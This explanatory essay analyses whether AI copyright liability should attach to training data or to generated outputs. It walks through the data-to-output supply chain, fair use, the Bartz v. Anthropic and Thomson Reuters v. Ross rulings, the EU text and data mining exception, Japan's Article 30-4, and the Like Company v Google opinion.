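# Should AI liability attach to training inputs or to generated outputs?

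## How training data, models and outputs come under the law

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and video. Developers train them on enormous collections of existing material, such as novels, news articles, photographs and songs, and much of it belongs to somebody. A trained system may produce something new, a close copy of an existing work, or a false statement about a real person. The law can therefore intervene at two points. Input-side rules govern what data a developer may acquire, copy or use to train a model. Output-side liability makes somebody legally responsible for what the trained model generates.

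In this debate, "input" means training data. Programmers also use the word for whatever a user types into a chatbot, which is better called the prompt. Prompts matter mainly to liability for outputs, where a court may want to know whether the user asked for the infringing passage.

Both approaches have influential backers. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, covers inputs, but it only requires developers to disclose what they trained on. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* reports that Google argued in a June 2026 policy paper for an approach that would "address outputs, not inputs".

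### One novel, five stages

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) traces a "supply chain" from creative works through datasets and models to generated output, because companies and users make choices with legal consequences all along it. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a later paper by Cooper and Grimmelmann, counts eight stages. Five are enough to follow a single novel that is still in copyright.

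Before training on a book, a developer has to obtain the file, whether by licensing it, scraping it from a website or downloading it from a shadow library, which is a pirate collection of complete books. Developers often call their data "publicly available", but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) points out that this may mean only that it is on the internet. One collection, Books3, held 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing tracker. Downloading a book makes a copy, and copyright gives the owner the exclusive right to make copies (the reproduction right). Liability can therefore arise before any training happens, depending on whether the developer had permission or a defence for that copy and whether a pirated source counts against it.

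The novel then goes into a dataset. The compiler, who may be a third party with no model of its own, converts the file, removes clutter and merges it with other collections. Some sources go in more than once, and The Pile, a public dataset assembled from 22 sources including Books3, contains several copies of many documents. Each of these steps reproduces the work again, and in the Copyright Office's view, deleting the files after training does not change whether the copying infringed. Cleaning sometimes removes the author's name and the copyright notice, which can give rise to a separate claim under US law. A developer that downloads the finished dataset makes its own copies and may be liable for them.

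Training comes third. A model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in it. The function 2x + 5 has two such numbers, while a modern language model has billions. The software feeds the model a passage of the novel as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for every position in the passage and for a vast number of other passages.

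The developer has copied the dataset onto fast storage, and the machines hold pieces of the novel in working memory while they run. US courts have disagreed about whether such brief copies count as copies under the law. One appeals court held that software loaded into memory was a copy, while another held that video passing through a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds was not. The disagreement may matter little here, because the developer has already made many longer-lasting copies. The larger question is whether a defence excuses the copying done for training.

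European scholars still disagree about whether training itself reproduces anything. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with Google funding, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) say that it does not, because training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) concludes that it may.

At the fourth stage the model may memorise some or all of the novel, retaining the text closely enough to reproduce it, even if nobody intends this. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that the patterns a model learns can be very abstract, very specific or anything in between, and that at the specific end "the pattern is the memorized training data". The U.S. Copyright Office gives an example from tests on Meta's Llama 3, using Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the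 model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and then gave each later word more than 90%. The first word alone therefore leads to the whole sentence at least 14% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That sentence is famous, and a model would reproduce few lines of an ordinary novel so readily, though how much models memorise varies widely. Courts and scholars dispute whether the weights are themselves a copy of the book. If they are, anyone who passes the weights on is also copying the book.

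In the last stage, a user types a prompt and the system answers. Most answers will contain nothing recognisable from the novel. But an answer that reproduces a chapter, or something substantially similar to it, probably infringes the reproduction right, and an adaptation may infringe the separate right to make derivative works. Getting a model to output memorised text is called extraction. It is hard to say who made the copy, because the user asked for it, the company running the chatbot generated it, and a different company may have trained the weights.

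### Who answers for the copied chapter

Direct liability is responsibility for one's own infringing act, and secondary liability is responsibility for one's part in someone else's. If the user made the copy, the chatbot company can be only secondarily liable, which is usually harder to prove.

Liability for outputs is harder to settle, largely because it is unclear whether it should depend on fault. Strict liability applies whatever the defendant knew or intended, whereas fault-based liability requires intention, knowledge or carelessness. Direct copyright infringement in the US is strict, so someone who copies a chapter honestly believing it is out of copyright has still infringed. Contributory infringement, the most familiar form of secondary liability, depends on the defendant's state of mind. Output-side liability could follow either standard. A strict rule would make a developer liable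 for a copied chapter in its model's output however good its precautions were, while a fault-based rule would require the court to decide what precautions were good enough.

Two lawyers set out the opposing positions at a 2025 conference of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Van Lindberg, a technology lawyer, compared AI developers to Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder, which the US Supreme Court declined in 1984 to hold liable for what viewers taped at home. Lindberg argued that models usually reproduce copyrighted text only when someone tries to extract it, so that person should be liable for the result. Simone Procas of The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, replied that users could not reach the material at all if the developer had not trained on it. Procas's argument is stronger where a model has memorised a work, because the model then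 supplies the text itself, whereas a Betamax was sold without any films in it.

Safe harbour rules have also long protected intermediaries, such as hosting services and search engines, from liability for what their users post or link to, normally on conditions. In US copyright law, a host that promptly takes down an infringing upload after notice from the owner does not owe damages for it. EU law protects hosts that act quickly once they know of illegal content. It is far from clear that these rules cover chatbots. Andres Guadamuz, in TechnoLlama's *Do androids dream of electric copyright?*, expects lawsuits over outputs to depend increasingly on secondary infringement and these intermediary defences. He thinks the comparison is useful only up to a point, however, because a model synthesises new material, while a host stores existing material.

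### The defences for training

In the US the main defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. The defendant has to prove it, and courts weigh four factors with no fixed formula. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and how far it serves a different purpose from the original (lawyers say "transformative"). The second is the nature of the work. A novel, being creative, gets stronger protection than a table of facts. The third is how much the defendant took. Training normally copies the whole book, though it may matter how much of it reaches the public. The fourth is the effect on the market for the work, which can mean lost sales, lost licence fees or, more controversially, market dilution, which is harm from large numbers of competing AI outputs that do not copy the book.

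Fair use is judged separately for each use of a work, so one use of a novel may be fair while another is not. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered the licensing of Andy Warhol's print of the musician Prince to a magazine, not Warhol's making of the print. The U.S. Copyright Office takes the same approach to AI and calls for a separate analysis of each use in development and deployment. The IAPP reports that the judge in the authors' case against Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, also considered the uses separately. He thought that training on books might be lawful but that keeping a library of pirated ones might not be.

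Trial courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is lawful. In June 2025 one federal judge in San Francisco, William Alsup, called training "quintessentially transformative", and two days later another, Vince Chhabria, warned that it could undermine the incentive to write, according to PYMNTS. The first appellate ruling came in September 2026 and went against the AI company. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the court upheld a finding of infringement against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had developed a search tool using material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, a legal database. The ruling's bearing on chatbots is uncertain. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case.

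The EU has a statutory exception instead of a balancing test. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive allows copying for text and data mining, defined as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The developer must have lawful access to the work, and the owner must not have opted out. For material on the open web, an opt-out normally has to be machine-readable. A European novelist who does nothing has therefore, in effect, allowed the mining of any lawfully accessible copy, while an American novelist can sue and wait for a court to weigh the fair use factors. Because the exception covers copies made for analysis, it gives no general licence to show users the work afterwards.

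Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, concluded in November 2026 that training a generative model counts as "mining" as a general rule. The question had been open for years. He gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach that court. It does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

### When the chatbot fetches the page

That opinion matters in practice mostly for a technique that the five stages leave out, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up material while it is answering. If a user asks a chatbot which drama won at last night's awards, the model writes a search query, the system runs it and adds the text of the top results to the prompt, and the model composes its answer from the expanded prompt. In another version, the developer copies documents into a database beforehand and the system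 searches the database. The U.S. Copyright Office observes that both versions reproduce the retrieved text. A chat service that stores its conversations may keep the copy for some time.

A chatbot can take the wording of its answer from a page the system fetched a second earlier. This is not training, because the model's weights do not change, and the answer is not memorised output. A news publisher could therefore keep all its articles out of every training set and still find a chatbot summarising that morning's front page. Removing memorised text from the model would not prevent this either.

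Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, complained that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and that Gemini had reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court to set the training questions aside as hypothetical, because there was no evidence that Google had used these articles for training. For answers that draw on retrieved articles, he proposed a test that the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises. The first step is to ask whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. The second is to examine the answer, which may relay the article's facts but can infringe the special right that EU law gives press publishers if it reuses the article's form of expression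 so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

On this view, the provider is liable for such uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against them. The first ground is much nearer to strict liability, while the second is close to a fault standard. The test also combines both sides of the debate, since liability depends on how the system obtained the text as well as what it did with it. Bonadio and Guadamuz would allow chatbots to do more. In their reading, the publishers' right does not cover a summary that paraphrases an article within "very short extracts".

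### What developers do in response

The practical test of a legal rule is how it changes developers' behaviour. Rules on training inputs and rules on outputs create different incentives for four kinds of behaviour.

An output filter is software that checks a prompt or a generated answer and blocks or changes it. A developer can add one without changing the model, so it is the obvious response to liability for outputs. In a lawsuit by music publishers, Anthropic agreed to a court order requiring it to maintain safeguards of this general kind. Filters sometimes fail, and users find ways around them.

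To suppress memorisation, developers have to work on the model itself, for example by removing duplicate copies of the novel from the dataset before training. This takes more effort than a filter, but the protection remains when the weights are copied to another system.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and a filter on the developer's own servers has no effect on those copies. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a count of more than six million downloads of one version of Llama 3 in a single month in 2025. A developer liable for whatever those copies produce might decide not to release the weights.

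Developers may also block lawful material. Lawyers call this over-removal when an internet host deletes material it was entitled to keep to avoid the risk of a lawsuit. ChatGPT's hidden instructions appear at one time to have barred it from making images in the style of any artist whose latest work came after 1912, though copyright does not protect a style as such. Input-side rules can have a similar but hidden effect when a developer leaves a lawful book out of the dataset because checking its legal status would cost more than the book is worth as training data.

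## The case for rules on training data

Supporters of input-side rules first argue that a developer can infringe copyright before its chatbot produces any output. If the developer needed permission to copy the works in its training set and had none, the copying itself was infringement, whatever the chatbot later produces or refuses to produce.

### Why a clean output comes too late

In *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tokyo give the fullest statement of this view. They dispute an assumption many other engineers make, that a model which no longer produces infringing text is legally as good as one that never saw the disputed work. Ways to stop a model from producing such text include output filters and machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights of a finished model to remove the influence of chosen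 training material.

Neither technique is perfect, but Utsunomiya and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that both are. Suppose the corrected model gives every answer to every prompt exactly the same probability as a model retrained from scratch without the disputed works would. No test of the outputs could then tell the two models apart. They argue that the corrected model's developer is still liable, because it copied the works and the other developer did not. Correcting the model does not undo the copying, though it may reduce the penalty, just as returning stolen goods may reduce a thief's sentence.

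This is a mostly orthodox description of copyright law, and it matches the U.S. Copyright Office's view of deleted training files. The argument shows that output controls cannot cure unlawful copying at the input stage, but it depends on the copying having been unlawful. The paper adopts that premise as its "legal baseline" and defends it mainly on the ground that generative models compete with the works they were trained on. If a court decides that training was fair use, there was no infringement to cure.

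Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that copying matters even when it never shows up in an output, because the developer keeps the benefit. It has saved the cost of licensing the works or commissioning substitutes, and it has reached the market sooner. Deleting the dataset afterwards removes neither advantage, since the finished model is just as capable as before. If deletion is the worst penalty a developer faces, it is rational to copy without permission and deal with the consequences later.

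Supporters of rules on training data want remedies that apply to the model itself. Their precedent is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. That case was a consumer protection settlement, which differs considerably from an order to destroy a language model for copyright infringement.

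Rules on training data also look easier to administer than rules on outputs. A developer assembles a training set a few times a year, whereas a popular chatbot produces an enormous number of answers, in private, to prompts that no author can predict. Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that would let an auditor confirm that a work was left out of the training set without seeing the rest of the data. They also suggest saving copies of the model throughout training, so that a developer could retrain from the point just before it used a disputed source.

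One difficulty is that the same paper says finding and removing every protected work before training has become "technically and economically unrealistic". It proposes reversing the default, so that a dataset would include only material with a machine-readable signal granting permission. Developers would then not have to work out what is protected, but the dataset would also exclude a great deal of material whose owners would not have minded its use and never set the signal.

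The last argument for rules on training data is that they help rightsholders get paid. A developer that must ask permission has to offer something for it, and some already do. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title for three years' use of their books in AI training. Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, wrote that the builders of good research tools "earn the right to be paid accordingly", a line that rightsholders like to quote and that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reproduces. Utsunomiya and colleagues add that developers have their own reason to pay, because models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can deteriorate and will need a continuing supply of human writing.

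Such a duty could rest on contract as well as copyright. A website's terms may forbid scraping, and a dataset's licence may allow research but not commercial use. The paper cites *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a US appeals court enforced a consumer-only licence on telephone listings that copyright did not protect. Contract claims help owners who can show that the developer agreed to their terms. They do little for an author whose novel came from a pirate site, since the author had no contract with anyone who supplied or used the copy. US courts also disagree about when federal copyright law overrides such claims.

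### Bartz v. Anthropic

The best-known test of these arguments is the lawsuit that Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought against Anthropic, which Judge William Alsup decided in part in June 2025. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from Books3 and two shadow libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books instead, many of them second-hand. It cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic kept the files in a permanent central library and used parts of that library to train its models.

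Alsup found emphatically that copying books for training was fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones that took up less room, and it had not shared the files. But the pirated library was not fair use, because Anthropic had meant to keep those books indefinitely, whether or not it ever trained on them, and later using some of them for a lawful purpose did not excuse taking them. Alsup doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought.

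The case was about inputs, but outputs affected this result. The authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their books, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public. Alsup was willing to assume that the models had retained compressed copies of the works. He still found the training to be fair use because none of that text was reaching users, and he said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

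This is a problem for the claim that filters are irrelevant. Utsunomiya and colleagues are right that a filter cannot undo an infringement, but in *Bartz* the filter was part of the reason the training did not infringe. Evidence about a model's outputs would therefore help an author who sues over training before a judge like Alsup.

The piracy claim survived, and Alsup certified a class action covering the books from the two shadow libraries. The eventual list included about 482,000 works. US law allows a court to award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so the minimum award would have been roughly $360 million and the theoretical maximum more than $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before legal fees, and the settlement received final approval in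 July 2026.

The list is far shorter than seven million partly because of many duplicates and partly because the class was limited to books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Authors who had never registered, including many outside the US, got nothing. For the listed works, the settlement released Anthropic from claims over its past conduct, including past training. It released no claims about infringing outputs, gave no licence for future training and did not cover unlisted works. Anthropic had to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two libraries, but it kept its models.

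The $3,000 per book in *Bartz* was the price of settling a piracy claim under the threat of statutory damages, though people sometimes treat it as the going price of a book for AI training. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that wants to train on a novel needs to buy only one copy, and the author earns nothing if that copy is second-hand. *Bartz* therefore supports a strong rule about how developers acquire data but offers very little to authors who hoped to be paid for the training. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed either part of the decision.

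### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Third Circuit's appellate ruling of 29 September 2026 is better news for supporters of input-side rules. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto started Ross Intelligence so that lawyers could search case law by asking ordinary questions. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, explains that the product took a question and returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions, none of them under copyright. It did not generate any text of its own.

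Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos that would teach the system which passages answer which questions. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write and attach to the matching passages. The passage graded "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. So Ross took the wording of those questions from Westlaw and, to a large extent, the editors' judgment about the answers.

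Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled. Bibas compared each one with the underlying opinion and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of them. He had left fair use to a jury in 2023, but he reversed himself in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), writing that wisdom "does not always find me". Utsunomiya and colleagues cite the 2023 decision for the holding against Ross, but that holding dates from 2025.

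Ross argued on appeal that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross used them only in training and showed them to nobody. The judges thought that this "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), but they looked at the purpose of the training. Ross used the headnotes to build a product that helps people find the law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for. The court called Ross's use "minimally transformative" at best.

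Brinsa (2026) describes the rest of the court's reasoning in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Google had been allowed to scan whole libraries for Google Books, but its search tool served a different purpose from reading and could send people to buy the books. Ross, by contrast, wanted to replace Westlaw, ran advertisements comparing the two, and won over some law firms. Earlier software cases had allowed copying where it was the only way to reach unprotected elements of a program. Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The headnotes' factual character counted slightly in Ross's favour, but the harm to Westlaw's own market counted against Ross.

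Ross showed its customers only public-domain text, which is the most important fact for the choice between inputs and outputs. Ross would not have been liable under a law that covered only outputs, yet Thomson Reuters was harmed by losing customers to it. Matthew Sag (2025), a law professor, thought the public-domain outputs were a reason to doubt the trial ruling. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, he found it "puzzling" that Bibas could accept that the system did not reproduce headnotes and still deny that the use was transformative. The appeals court in effect answered that a competitor's internal copying can do damage even when none of it is visible.

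### How far the Ross ruling reaches

Bibas noted that "only non-generative AI" was before him, and the appeals judges later made the same point. Thomson Reuters also made it in its appeal brief, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, and the judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The decision also does not bind the courts in California and New York, where most of the big generative AI lawsuits are.

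Rightsholders nonetheless expect the ruling to extend to generative AI. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which lobbies for copyright owners, and the News/Media Alliance (2025), a trade body for publishers, had both filed briefs supporting Thomson Reuters. After the ruling, Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance. The best support for this reading is that the judges treated training as an intermediate step. If the purpose of a use is the purpose of the finished product, a developer can no longer defend training on the ground that no human reads the copies it uses.

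The Authors Alliance, a group of writers who favour wide access to their work, sided with Ross. In its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen says that the court did "a disservice to fair use" and misunderstood the doctrine of merger. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the expression of a fact or idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the expression would amount to protecting the fact or idea itself. The group's earlier *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) had argued against Bibas that headnotes mostly repeat or lightly paraphrase what a court said, and that the availability of a few other wordings does not make them original. The appeals court disagreed because the editors had to decide which points mattered and how to word them, but it left open whether a headnote that copies an opinion word for word would qualify.

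The group also worries more broadly about everyone else who copies in order to produce something different. Its brief, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company’s Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025), gave the examples of artists who sketch famous paintings and researchers who copy texts to extract facts. On this account, the ruling is dangerous because its logic does not depend on the details of Ross's software, which is also why the Copyright Alliance finds it promising.

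Before the appeal was argued, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed the main differences between the Ross case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's system was not generative, the headnotes were less creative than most of the works in those suits, and Ross competed more directly with its source. The headnotes' low creativity helped Ross a little, so a novelist would start from a stronger position than Thomson Reuters did. But most authors would struggle to show such direct competition, because hardly anyone decides against buying a particular novel after subscribing to a chatbot.

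The outcome depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the purpose. "Helping people find the law" fitted both Westlaw and Ross. Utsunomiya and colleagues say that a generative model meets the same demand as its training data, for expressive text, code or images. At that level of generality, every chatbot shares a purpose with every book. Alsup described the purpose of training more narrowly, as learning how language works in order to produce something new, and under that description the overlap disappears. The Third Circuit did not need to choose, since Ross and Westlaw were rivals under any description. I would not treat the two cases as opposites, because a legal chatbot trained on headnotes would probably lose under both.

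Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes an April 2026 ruling in which the same court found that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, was probably making fair use of privately written technical standards, even though it republished them word for word. The standards had become part of the law, and their owner had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking business from it. In the next cases, evidence of lost business may matter more than whether the defendant's model is generative.

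Paying authors for training data depends on a licensing market, and the trial judges also disagree about whether harm to that market counts. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross. Alsup refused to count lost training fees against Anthropic, reasoning that copyright does not entitle authors to that market. The question is circular because a fee is lost only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide. Utsunomiya and colleagues rely on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), where an appeals court did count lost fees for photocopying journal articles because a working licensing system already existed. If courts follow that approach, each new licensing deal makes the next unlicensed use harder to defend.

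### Europe's copyright-policy duty

The EU's AI Act regulates training inputs. Article 53 requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish a summary of the training data.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out what such a policy should contain. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise not to bypass paywalls or other technical barriers when they crawl the web, to keep their crawlers off recognised piracy sites and to obey machine-readable opt-outs. They also name a contact for complaints. Although the code is the EU's main instrument on training data, one commitment covers outputs. Signatories must take proportionate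 technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works.

The copyright duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Code remains voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can point to the Code as evidence of compliance, while non-signatories have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

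This duty is close to the "process compliance" that Utsunomiya and colleagues call for, but nobody is paid directly under it. An author who opts out is left out of the training data and, to be paid, must find a developer willing to buy a licence. The duty is owed to the regulator, so an author who suspects a breach can complain but must sue under ordinary copyright law to recover any money.

### Learning, small contributions and the cost of licences

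The most common objection to such rules is that a model learns from books much as people do, and people don't need a licence to learn. Judge Alsup found the comparison persuasive. He saw the authors' fear of competing works as no different from a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival writers.

The U.S. Copyright Office replies that students may not copy a whole library to educate themselves and have to buy or borrow the books. This is a good reply, but it supports only a duty to acquire the books lawfully, which *Bartz* already imposes. To justify a duty to pay for the learning itself, supporters need a further difference between the model and the student. The obvious candidate is scale, since a developer can sell what its model has learned to millions of customers at once. Because that is an argument about market harm, supporters need evidence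 of such harm.

A second objection is that any single work adds almost nothing. Removing one novel from a dataset of millions would not make the model worse in any way a user could notice, so it is unclear what the novel's author would be paid for. This is a weak defence to infringement. Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but, as Brinsa reports, the court replied that each headnote is a complete work in itself.

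The case for rules on training data is more serious as an argument about price. Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest dividing royalties using Data Shapley, a measure from game theory. It is the average improvement a work makes to the model when added, taken over every order in which the works could be added. Suppose a model is worth nothing with neither of two similar books, 10 with either one and 12 with both. Removing one book from the pair lowers the value by only 2, which makes each look nearly worthless. But whichever book is added first contributes 10 and the other contributes 2, so each averages 6, and the two shares add up to the full 12.

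The method shows how works that are individually dispensable can be valuable together, but it does not make the individual payments large. A fund of $1 billion divided equally among ten million books would pay $100 a book. Calculating exact Shapley values would require retraining the model on a vast number of combinations of works, so any practical scheme would have to use approximations that authors and developers could dispute.

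The remaining objection is that only the richest companies can afford licences. Anthropic could absorb a $1.5 billion settlement, having announced $13 billion of new investment in the same week. Ross shut down its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it finally lost. If every developer had to negotiate with thousands of publishers, established companies would have the lawyers and money to do it, but a start-up probably would not.

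Utsunomiya and colleagues answer that transaction costs are a problem of market design. The Copyright Clearance Center already sells collective licences for other kinds of copying, and they propose similar bodies for training data, which would have to license every developer on fair and non-discriminatory terms. That would remove the cost of thousands of separate negotiations. The effect on small developers would depend on how the fee is set. A share of revenue would cost a start-up little in its first years, while a flat fee for each work could keep it out of the market. They propose "a single standardized fee" without saying which kind.

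## The case for liability for outputs

Supporters of output-side liability would do without licensing bodies and royalty formulas. In *AI and Copyright*, Dana Rao (2026), a former general counsel of Adobe, calls such schemes "far-fetched" and expects their calculations to be inaccurate. Rao would let developers train on copyrighted works without permission but hold them strictly liable whenever a model generates a copy.

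*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that governments have mostly focused on inputs, and cites the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang for the case for focusing on outputs instead. Zhang uses the phrase "positive-sum solutions" in the subtitle of *Input Out, Output in* (2025), meaning solutions that leave both sides better off. Developers would get their training data, and authors would keep their protection against copies that draw readers away from their work.

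### Where the harm happens

No one reads a novel when a model is trained on it, so training does not reduce the author's sales. The author loses sales only if a chatbot later gives someone so much of the novel that they no longer want to buy it. On this view, liability should attach when such a substitute reaches the public.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is awkward for this argument because Ross took customers from Thomson Reuters without showing them anything that belonged to it. A consistent supporter of output-side liability has to say that Thomson Reuters lost those customers to competition, which copyright does not exist to prevent. That position is defensible, but it lets a rival use the work of Thomson Reuters' editors to build a product that replaces them, as long as nobody sees the work itself.

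Outputs are also easier to judge than inputs. A court can compare a chatbot's answer with a novel and decide whether their protected parts are substantially similar, as US courts already do with songs and films. That test leaves ideas, facts and styles free to use, and *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* predicts that most generated outputs will pass it. The novel's author must prove copying as well as similarity, because someone who independently writes the same sentence does not infringe. A page of identical text is good evidence of copying by itself. For a looser resemblance, the author may have to show that the model trained on the book, which requires evidence about inputs.

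Finally, allowing training without a license spares uses that cannot hurt an author. A developer might train one model on novels to correct spelling and another to transcribe speech, and neither would ever reproduce a chapter. If training data had to be licensed, the developer would still have to pay for the novels in both cases. Rao makes this point about training data generally, and it is probably the best practical reason to prefer a rule on outputs, under which developers would pay only for products that copy.

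### Japan's exception

Japan has had a law close to this since January 2019. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone use a work, in any way and as far as necessary, if the purpose is not for them or anyone else to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Reading a novel is enjoyment in this sense, but counting its words is not, and the statute names data analysis as an example of a permitted use. The exception covers commercial developers and, unlike the EU's, does not let owners opt out.

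Japan's exception for training does not cover a use that would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency's 2024 guidance also excludes a developer who trains a model in order to reproduce the creative expression in its training set, perhaps by further training an existing model on one illustrator's pictures, because such a developer intends people to enjoy the pictures. So even in Japan, the lawfulness of training can depend on what outputs the developer intends.

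The exception does not cover outputs. If a generated picture resembles a protected one and derives from it, the ordinary rules on infringement apply.

### *Like Company v Google*

Advocate General Szpunar arrived at a similar division by a different route. The lawsuit grew out of a summary of an article about dolphins. In July 2023, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, one of Like Company's portals reported that a Hungarian singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. The portal is free to read and lives on advertising. Somebody later asked Gemini for a summary in Hungarian. The answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and reported criticism of the plan. None of that was in the article. (The answer also put the pool's volume at 1,000 cubic metres, although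 a pool of that size would hold 1,875.)

Like Company made no copyright claim and sued under the press publishers' right, which lets publishers control online copying of their publications by internet services. The right is meant to protect publishers' investment, so the company did not have to prove that each article was an original work of authorship.

After the hearing in March 2026, Guadamuz objected in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026) to a line of questions from Szpunar that seemed to threaten the separate treatment of training and outputs. Szpunar ultimately kept the two firmly separate. He thought the case's questions on training were hypothetical, partly because the press right covers only "online use" of an article and training is not such a use. He answered them anyway, but warned that some of his views on them were provisional.

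On training, Szpunar first found that developers copy the works they train on, contrary to Bonadio and Guadamuz, so developers need a defence. He then considered the wording, context and purpose of the text and data mining exception. The directive's list of what mining can produce is expressly open-ended, and he concluded that training generally qualifies for the exception.

An exception in EU copyright law must also satisfy the three-step test. It must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner. Szpunar thought that training met all three conditions, although he accepted that it could cost authors money. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, found statements in the opinion that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would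 reduce its revenue. Szpunar also wrote that individual licences would carry considerable transaction costs, and that copyright does not protect against competition as such. Because the exception still depends on opt-outs, European owners who opt out in time keep a veto that Rao would not give them.

Szpunar wanted the Court to decide the questions about chatbots' answers. He classed a chatbot's retrieval of an article as an online use, so the press right applies. Under his test, the provider infringes that right if the chatbot reaches the article unlawfully, which includes getting round an effective block on scraping, or if its answer is recognisable enough to replace the article. A paraphrased answer can still infringe. If recognisable expression appears systematically in the chatbot's answers, the provider also infringes the publisher's separate right to make the publication available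 to the public.

Like Company's example probably fails this test, as Szpunar indicated. The article was open to everyone, and a summary full of invented details is hardly a recognisable version of it. A chatbot's errors can therefore help its provider, because an answer that strays further from the article copies less of it. An accurate summary that relayed only the facts would also be lawful, even if it satisfied every reader and the portal lost all its visits.

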